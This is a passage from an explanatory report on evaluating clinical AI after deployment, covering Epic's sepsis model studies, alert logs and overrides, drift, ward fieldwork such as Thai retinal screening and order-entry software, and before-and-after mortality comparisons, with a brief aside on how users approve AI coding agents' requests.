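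Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had timed the onset by when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Such a model can be accurate by Epic's definition and still give clinicians little new information.

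### Predictions made after clinicians had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this suspicion on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the original model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. They used orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had begun to respond. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

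| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, and those orders raise the model's score. The model also has less data early in a stay, which could explain part of the drop in performance. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits.

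Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported similar results for emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. They analysed 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in Houston in 2023, after the alert had gone live. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in 550 of these (about 8%) sepsis followed within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. One reason may be that the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. A silent trial that recorded when the score passed 6 would have made these warnings look earlier than they were.

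The model's accuracy also varied with the patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. If so, a hospital with very sick patients cannot rely on a good result from a hospital with healthier ones.

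### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. At a sensitivity of 60%, the positive predictive value was 13–26% for the new version and 7–14% for the original. The new version did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate.

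This is an improvement and answers much of the criticism of the original. But reaching 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

The revised model's measured performance also depends on what researchers count as a prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local training. They first judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, as most studies do, using only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.86, with six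 false alerts for every true one. They then tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse would experience, because a nurse cannot know in advance which score will be the highest.

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later, better-timed ones. The simulation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who saw the first alert might still be watching the patient.

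*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the dispute over definitions matters. In a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, the researchers trained the revised model on local data and scored it on 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value |
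|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

The number of sepsis cases varies by a factor of about two and a half depending on the definition, even though the patients and scores are the same. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts are most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis. A vendor and a critic could each report the definition and measure that suited them.

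The Sepsis-3 definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and on average suggested starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Dutta and colleagues' model gave its warning a median of 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The clinicians had an advantage because the patients they read about did have sepsis, so they might not have acted so early on a busy ward. Even so, an alert that counts as early under Sepsis-3 could reach many clinicians after they had decided to treat.

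### Overrides and approvals in the logs

Once staff can see the output, logs can show how they respond. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists useful records, including the delivery of each alert, its acknowledgment, the clinician's response and the time to action. For tools that draft text, logs can also capture edits and reviewing time. A hospital needs to record these steps separately, because otherwise an alert that nobody opened looks the same as one that a doctor read and rejected.

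Response rates vary widely, and the 89% at Johns Hopkins is far above what other systems typically get. At another institution, *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports one medical evaluation for every five alerts and one sepsis diagnosis for every 4.1 patients evaluated, or about 20 alerts per diagnosis. The first ratio does not show whether there was a good reason to leave the other four alerts without a medical evaluation.

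Logs can also help explain alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues proposed two possible mechanisms, overload and desensitisation, and looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A heavier workload alone did not have this effect, and responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. On this evidence, removing repeated alerts would probably help more than reducing the number of patients each clinician sees.

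Programmers face a similar stream of interruptions when they use an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software for them and may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. A separate Anthropic study that year found that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Perhaps some of them had stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble instead. This could be a sensible way to supervise an agent if they notice the trouble before the agent does something irreversible.

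The approval rate alone does not show whether users are careful. Suppose that one of 100 requests is harmful and that two users each approve 93 of them. If the first user chooses which seven to refuse at random, there is a 93% chance that the harmful request is approved. The second user might refuse the harmful request and six harmless ones.

The same problem arises with overrides in medicine, where a high override rate might look like widespread neglect even when most of the overrides are right. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed 62% of the sepsis alerts they evaluated. From the counts that Henry and colleagues published, this comes to roughly 17,400 dismissals, of which only about 2,200 concerned patients who later met the criteria for sepsis. By that standard, about 87% of the dismissals were right. In every 1,000 alerts evaluated, about 270 were true, and clinicians dismissed 78 of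 those. The override rate would have been the same if they had dismissed 62% of alerts without looking at the patients, but they would have dismissed 167 true ones.

Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about agreement. Clinicians who follow a risk score closely, or barely edit a draft, may have found it accurate or may not have checked it. Disagreement is just as ambiguous. In a study they cite, AI and human reviewers extracted quality measures from hospital records, and in nearly half of the discrepancies the AI was correct and the human was wrong.

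A hospital therefore needs someone to judge a sample of cases independently, including alerts that staff accepted. Reviewing only the overrides would catch under-reliance but miss automation bias. The time staff spend on each review can help to choose the sample. A long draft approved in two seconds is worth checking, for example, though an experienced doctor may need only two seconds to dismiss an obviously false alarm. Developers of coding agents can also insert harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse, but a hospital could hardly do the same with false sepsis alerts on a working ward.

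### Drift

A model's accuracy can change after the first evaluation because patients, equipment or treatment change. Researchers call this drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated the revised Epic model's performance for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and detected no drift. The model version stayed the same throughout. But five and a half months is a short period, and it left out the winter, when respiratory infections change the mix of patients.

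Drift is easier to measure in a silent trial than in a tool that people use, because alerts can change the outcomes that analysts use to score the model. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without an alert, and early treatment prevents it in 10 of those 30. The measured positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20%. A monitoring dashboard would show the model getting worse, even though it has not changed and patients are better off. The hospital could then retrain or retire a model that works.

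Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if clinicians order cultures and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts them to do so for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models. This is some reassurance, although the old alerts could already have had the same effect.

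Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomising the use of the alert where possible, so that analysts can separate its effect on patients from changes in the model. Few published accounts describe what hospitals do in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how organisations oversee clinical AI already in use, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for withdrawing models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them.

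## Watching and questioning operators at work

A log can show that a nurse dismissed a sepsis alert after four seconds, but not that the nurse had just left the bedside and had already called the doctor. Researchers learn this by watching work on the ward or asking the people who work there. Observers record what people do, in what order, with which tools and with what interruptions. Interviewers ask people about their reasons and about rare events that an observer is unlikely to see. Researchers can also survey many people with the same questions to help find out whether others are familiar with a problem that one nurse described.

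### Work as prescribed and work as done

Work as prescribed is the job as set out in procedures and job descriptions, and work as done is what people actually do. To compare them, an observer can map the prescribed steps from the documents, then follow staff through their shifts and mark every point where they skip a step, add one or change the order. The observer then asks the staff why they made these changes and has them check the finished map.

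For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (2024), Bienefeld, Keller and Grote made a map of this kind to study which intensive care tasks AI should take on. Bienefeld watched clinicians for 30 morning shifts, about 255 hours in all. The researchers used the notes, job profiles and organisational charts to reduce the work to six core tasks, and two department heads checked the result. Someone who watches only morning shifts would miss patterns like the one at Johns Hopkins, where clinicians dismissed true sepsis alerts more often in the evening and at night. People may also take more care while someone is watching, as in usability tests.

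*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared how a developer planned for its software to be used with how staff used it at several UK family doctors' surgeries. Patients filled in an online questionnaire, and the software, made up mostly of hand-written rules, suggested which team should respond, how and how soon. Staff could approve all three suggestions with one click. The developer had designed the screens for surgeries where a dedicated group of doctors sorted large numbers of requests. But at some other surgeries, administrative staff did the sorting, and at a few the evaluators struggled to find anyone using the new features. Some surgeries received so many requests that they closed the online form early.

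The same evaluation shows how observation can mislead about causes. To prepare for the software, the surgeries replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour", with three: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the share of patients at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same. Instead, it shifted significantly before the algorithm had made any suggestions. An observer who arrived after the launch might well have attributed the change in staff decisions to the AI.

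### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of nurses in Thailand who used a Google system to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch the nurses work and interview them.

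Before the AI arrived, a nurse photographed each patient's eyes and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt they could recognise the disease but not judge its severity. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually heard back one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours. The process could take up to ten weeks. Google's system was over 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

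The system rejected any image below a set quality, which was a reasonable precaution against guessing. But the nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the journey unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

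Slow internet connections added to the delays, because the system processed the images remotely. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said the clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes. If each patient needed two images, uploading took at most three of those minutes, so other delays, perhaps outages or retakes, probably took up much of the rest.

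An accuracy test that leaves out the images the model refuses to grade can completely miss how rejections affect patients. A developer could raise the measured accuracy by setting a stricter quality threshold, but more patients would then have to travel. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the study's protocol to address this problem. Instead of referring these patients automatically, they first had eye specialists review the ungradable images alongside the medical records.

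The nurses also saw advantages. Several said doctors dismissed their assessments, and hoped the system's results would support those assessments. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Google was studying its own product, which is a reason to give the complaints more weight than the praise.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, it caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened vision. The regional retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard caught 84.8%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The fieldwork was about conditions in the clinics, so these results do not contradict it. The researchers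 referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many journeys the rejected images caused.

Neither the fieldwork nor the accuracy study established whether patients were better off. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called benefits such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven" and pointed out that specialist care might not be available to the patients the system identified. To learn whether the system prevents blindness, researchers would have to follow patients for years and compare them with similar patients screened the old way.

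The algorithm has since gone into much wider use. In Thailand, Google (2025) announced a partnership to offer free screening to a million people in underserved communities over ten years. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 patients there and found a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe or worse disease. That figure measures how well the algorithm grades images. Finding out how clinics now cope with the images it rejects would take more fieldwork.

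### An ordering system that made some errors easier

*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) is the classic observational study of hospital software. The software it examined let doctors enter prescriptions on a screen instead of on paper. It was rule-based, with no machine learning or predictions. Published studies reported that such systems cut medication errors by up to 81%.

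The researchers had not set out to challenge that view. They began by studying stress and the sources of prescribing errors among doctors in training at a 750-bed US teaching hospital. In 14 interviews with these doctors, the ordering system emerged as one source of errors. The researchers then held five focus groups, interviewed senior doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technology managers, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They wrote their survey last so they could ask about problems they had already heard of or seen. It reached 261 doctors in training, 88% of those who used the system regularly.

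They identified 22 ways in which the system made errors more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered over several computer and paper systems, and the other twelve because the software's screens and rules did not fit how people worked. For example, seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, some of which did not show the patient's name. Staff also had to cancel an old prescription separately from entering a new one, so a patient could receive both doses.

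One of the 22 came from doctors misreading a dose listed on the screen. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 20 or 30 mg, but the pharmacy stocks it in 10 mg units. The screen lists 10 mg, and a doctor who rarely prescribes the drug takes this to be the usual or lowest effective dose and orders it. The patient then gets a half or a third of the usual dose and may be undertreated. In the survey, 73% of the doctors said they had used the display in the previous three months to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug.

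Another problem was that antibiotic prescriptions lapsed by accident. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days at a time, and on the second day someone put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors ordered drugs on the computer, which showed no reminder, so they often missed the sticker and did not renew the prescription. Colleagues who noticed the gap could not tell whether someone had stopped the drug on purpose, and some gaps continued indefinitely. A patient with a serious infection could go untreated in the meantime. Of the doctors surveyed, 83% had seen at least one such gap in three months.

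Both examples are relevant to AI because neither depends on how the software works internally. The 10 mg on the screen correctly showed what the pharmacy stocked, but doctors used it to answer a different question, much as they might mistake a sepsis score of 30% for a diagnosis. Even if a language model had chosen the perfect antibiotic, the prescription would still have lapsed on the third day. The study provides much less evidence about automation bias, because the system mostly recorded and displayed information and did not make judgements about the patient.

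Critics soon objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the research, cautioned that one hospital's experience with one product might not apply widely. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied a single hospital, but saw no reason to think this product was worse than its competitors. It had held up to 60% of the market. A more serious limitation, which they also acknowledged, is that they did not compare the system with paper, so it may have prevented more errors than it caused.

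The survey percentages are also not error rates, because they count the doctors who reported a problem rather than the times it happened. If ten doctors see the same lapsed antibiotic, all ten can report it, while a lapse that nobody notices goes unreported. Koppel and colleagues write in their abstract that three quarters of the doctors had observed each of these risks, which they take to mean that the risks arise weekly or more often. But for the eight problems listed in their table, between 51% and 92% of doctors reported the problem at all in three months, and between 22% and 55% reported it a few times a week or more. To get a rate, the researchers would have had to count lapsed prescriptions in the pharmacy's records and divide by the number of antibiotic courses.

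### Workarounds

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the job done when the official way is blocked or too slow. Workarounds rarely show up in incident reports, because the work gets done. Observers find them by comparing the procedure with what they see, and by asking about anything that seems out of place, such as a handwritten list next to a computer. The table below classifies workarounds by the obstacle people are avoiding and by the new risk or drawback. The last column is partly inference.

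| Workaround | Obstacle | New risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thai nurses retake or edit a rejected photograph | The system's quality threshold | Lost time; editing might hide a sign of disease |
| Nurses at the US hospital record drugs at the end of the shift | Recording each dose means finding a free terminal and logging on | Doctors cannot trust the recorded times |
| Staff at the same hospital record insulin on paper | The same slow recording screens | Two records that may disagree |
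| UK surgeries close the online form early | More requests than staff can handle | Later patients cannot send a request |

Knowing the obstacle helps identify who could remove it. Designers can speed up a recording screen, but only managers can add staff to handle more requests. The new risk belongs in its own row of the use-related risk analysis, since the analysts probably did not think of it when they first drew up the table.

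Workarounds can also corrupt the data that AI relies on. Nurses told Koppel and colleagues that they recorded up to 60% of their drugs later than they gave them. If a model were trained on those entries as though they were accurate, it would learn the wrong times for many doses. Anyone analysing the hospital's logs would get the same wrong times, and might never suspect it without talking to a nurse.

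### Language models and AI scribes in use

Observational studies of newer systems are scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases up to September 2026 for reports on agentic AI. They counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal through several steps, changed what it did next in response to new information, and used an outside tool, acted on its surroundings or handed a case over when circumstances called for it. Of 28 reports, 13 met all the criteria, and only two of those evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients. Four of the other 11 were about robots and involved no nurses or patients.

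In one of the two live evaluations, patients at an outpatient reception talked to a chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected that it was uncertain. Patients were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses. But the system failed to flag six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, and the researchers did not measure how much work it saved the nurses overall.

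In the other study, an AI system made 1,606 phone calls to prepare patients for procedures, and a registered nurse reviewed every call. The researchers estimated that this took 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient, compared with 20 minutes for the usual method. They calculated the 8.9 minutes from the time between nurses' signatures on successive reports, excluding any interval of 40 minutes or more, so 45 minutes spent on one difficult patient would not have counted. The 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate. An observer with a stopwatch could have timed both methods in the same way.

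El Arab and colleagues also describe a study of dizziness and balance disorders, although it did not meet all their criteria. Nurses read an AI's questions to patients and typed in standardised versions of the answers. The AI's first diagnosis matched the specialist's in 140 of 176 patients, but nobody independently checked how the nurses had reworded what patients said. A nurse who changed "the room sort of tilts" to "vertigo" would have done part of the diagnosis. Observers or recordings could show how often that happened.

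AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) explains that an inaccurate note may result from the model's training data, a screen that makes the draft hard to review, or a microphone that did not pick up the conversation. The finished note looks the same in all three cases, but someone in the room might notice that the patient was facing away from the microphone. The article proposes a way to assess scribes and does not report a field study. Two of its five authors work for Suki, which sells a scribe. Biro and colleagues concede that few vendors provide systematic evidence of how clinicians find errors in the drafts.

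### When users misjudge the effect of a tool

Asking users whether a tool helps them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. According to Dubach (2026), the programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In comments on Willison's weblog, one of the researchers said that expert forecasters had also been far too optimistic.

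The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but concluded in February 2026 that the data were unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rejects the claim, made by some people online, that the update proved an 18% gain in productivity. METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

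Refusals can distort the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI would save 40 of 100 programmers half their time and the other 60 a tenth of it, an average saving of 26%. If the 40 refuse to work without AI, the trial includes only the other 60 and measures a saving of 10%. As with silent trials, a hospital would do better to test a tool before its nurses depend on it.

Surveys can still be useful despite the programmers' mistake. To say whether AI saved time, the programmers had to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Koppel and colleagues mostly asked doctors what they had done or seen, which is easier to answer, although memory is fallible too. Clinicians' favourable answers about the language model in the Kenyan clinics should be treated as cautiously as the programmers' estimates. A hospital that surveys nurses about its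 sepsis alerts will learn more by asking what they did about the last alert than by asking whether the alerts make patients safer.

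## Comparisons before and after installation

To find out whether an alert saves lives, a hospital can compare its death rates before and after installing it. The records already exist, and nobody has to work without the alert. The comparison also measures patient outcomes, which most of the methods described so far do not. But it measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two periods, not just the alert.

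### What else can move the numbers

When hospitals install alert software, they usually also train staff, rewrite protocols and appoint someone to follow up on late antibiotics. Any of these changes might save lives without the alert.

Death rates may also have been falling before the alert was installed. Suppose deaths among sepsis patients drop by half a percentage point a year for unrelated reasons. A hospital that compares the two years before installation with the year after will find a drop of 0.75 points even if the alert does nothing, because the midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart. A hospital that buys the alert after an unusually bad year will probably see an improvement too, since a more typical year tends to follow a bad one.

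The patients may differ as well. Sepsis patients do worse in winter, so an alert that goes live in December starts at a disadvantage.

Changes in how staff record diagnoses are harder to spot. Suppose that 100 patients a year are diagnosed with sepsis and 20 of them die. The alert then leads doctors to diagnose sepsis in another 25 patients with milder illness. One of them dies, the same number as would have died without the alert. The death rate falls from 20% to 16.8% (21 of 125) even though the alert has saved nobody.

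Analysts can adjust for age, severity and season, and can project the earlier trend forward. It is better still to find a similar hospital without the alert and subtract its change over the same period:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the alert) − (after − before, without it)

If deaths fall from 10% to 8% at the first hospital and from 10% to 9% at the second, the estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point. This assumes that the two hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. None of the studies below had such a comparison hospital.

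### Three children's hospitals with one vendor

Researchers at three US children's hospitals compared deaths before and after the hospitals installed computerised order entry, the kind of software that Koppel and colleagues had used interviews and a survey to link to prescribing errors. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred to Pittsburgh from other hospitals, to test whether the software reduced deaths (*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*). Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) studied a children's intensive care unit in Seattle (*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*). In 2010 Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported on almost all inpatients at Stanford's children's hospital.

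| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Number of patients or discharges | 1,394 before, 548 after | 2,533 in total | 80,063 before, 17,432 after |
| Death rate before and after | 2.80%, then 6.57% | 4.22%, then 3.46% | 1.01%, then 0.72% |
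| Result after adjustment | Odds of death 3.28 times as high (95% interval 1.94 to 5.55) | No significant change | 20% lower (95% interval 0.8% to 40%) |

At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 Pittsburgh children would have died after the installation, but 36 did. The five months after the installation ran from October to March, so winter illness might have caused the extra deaths. However, the association between the installation and higher mortality remained when the researchers compared matching five-month periods, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006).

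All three hospitals were customers of the same vendor, Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), and Seattle installed the same system as Pittsburgh. But hospitals configure these systems heavily, and Longhurst said Stanford had made "a tremendous amount" of changes to the core product. Doctors at the three hospitals therefore did not all use the same screens, and they certainly did not follow the same procedures.

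In Pittsburgh, doctors had been able to write orders while a child was still on the way. After the change, they had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (2006), a letter by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues replying to Han and colleagues, points out that the hospital also moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. Nurses had previously taken urgent drugs straight from an automated cabinet near the bedside. After the change, the order had to go through the computer first, says Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). He estimated that a child entering intensive care might need 10 to 20 clicks, and said doctors could not add orders while a pharmacist was working on earlier ones. The hospital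 had no working order sets, which are prepared lists of the usual orders for a condition. The system went live over six days, three months after staff training, according to *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007).

Seattle's managers talked to Pittsburgh's before they installed the system. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that Seattle's managers prepared order sets, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Because Seattle's staff already knew what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh, their installation was not an independent repeat of Pittsburgh's.

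Stanford spent 18 months planning, tested the system in parallel with paper, and built about 300 order sets. It still had the same registration problem as Pittsburgh, because staff could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough. Longhurst said in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that the hospital kept those babies' orders on paper for six months. Like Pittsburgh, Stanford switched over all at once, so it is hard to blame Pittsburgh's results on the speed of the switch alone.

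### Why the procedures are a lead and not a verdict

Delay is a plausible explanation for the Pittsburgh deaths. Children who have just arrived by ambulance or helicopter may need drugs within minutes, and nearly every change in Pittsburgh added a step between the doctor's decision and the dose. Longhurst says the rise in deaths came entirely in the first three months, which would fit with staff still learning a slow procedure. At Stanford, urgent drugs reached patients about 20% faster after the installation.

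But the Pittsburgh data cannot show which of the steps mattered. Schneider and colleagues count five changes at the same time, of which order entry itself was only one. Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues, in *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients in an Academic Emergency Department*, describe a hospital in Minneapolis that introduced a different vendor's system in 2007. Its doctors could not enter orders before a patient arrived either, which cost them three to five minutes. Among nearly 6,000 critically ill patients, the death rate was 10.32% in the year before and 10.31% in the year after. Most drugs were already in the room, though, and doctors could still order immediately life-saving ones aloud. Perhaps late registration does little harm as long as the drugs are within reach. That is a guess from comparing two very different hospitals, but managers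 could act on it cheaply by keeping emergency drugs at the bedside. (The Minneapolis result was not entirely reassuring, since the share of patients who went home from hospital fell from 66.8% to 64.3%.)

The patients also differed. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collected comments from seven experts and concluded that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were "almost non-comparable". The closest match to Pittsburgh's patients is the 284 children whom other hospitals had transferred to Seattle's intensive care unit. Their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which corresponds to 12 deaths among 125 children before installation and 10 among 159 after it. If their odds of death had risen as much as Pittsburgh's, about 41 of the 159 would have died. The Seattle data therefore rule out an increase that large in its own unit, but there were too few deaths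 to rule out a smaller one. A rough calculation gives a range from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of three.

Stanford's result is the weakest evidence of the three that software reduced deaths. The lower end of the interval is close to no effect, and the earlier period goes back to 2001, so the comparison includes years of other improvements. In Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst lists some from about the same time, including rapid response teams, changes in intensive care staffing and a training programme for new nurses. He calls the finding a correlation. The unadjusted fall in the death rate would mean about 51 fewer deaths over 18 months. When the researchers instead compared deaths with the number expected from data on 42 similar hospitals, they got 36 fewer, and the rapid response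 teams may have prevented some of those deaths.

The three studies show that hospitals can install the same vendor's product and see very different death rates afterwards, so a hospital should not expect the same result as another hospital just because it uses the same software. The studies do not establish that order entry caused deaths among children in Pittsburgh or prevented them at Stanford.

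The choice of outcome also mattered, because the Pittsburgh hospital would have called the project a success if it had counted only drug errors. An earlier study there had found significantly less harm from drugs after the installation. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a review of the wider literature, similarly found that order entry is associated with about half as many medication errors. Of the 16 studies it pooled, 13 also used before-and-after designs.

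### Sepsis alerts and lower mortality

*Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) compared deaths before and after a 746-bed hospital in Greenville, South Carolina, turned on alerts from the Epic model. The comparison covered patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, the group with the most to gain from an alert. Their death rate fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower (95% interval 20% to 61%).

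The drop in deaths is surprising for a model that did so poorly at Michigan. A weak model can still help if the few patients it catches are the ones doctors would have missed. One strength of the study is that the model ran silently in the earlier period, so the researchers could use the same score to pick patients in both periods. But if the alert caused the whole drop, it prevented about a third of the deaths in this group, which seems a lot for a prompt to look at a patient. The researchers also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which staff might have used more freely once alerts drew attention to the condition. They reasonably call their study "hypothesis generating" and ask for a more rigorous design.

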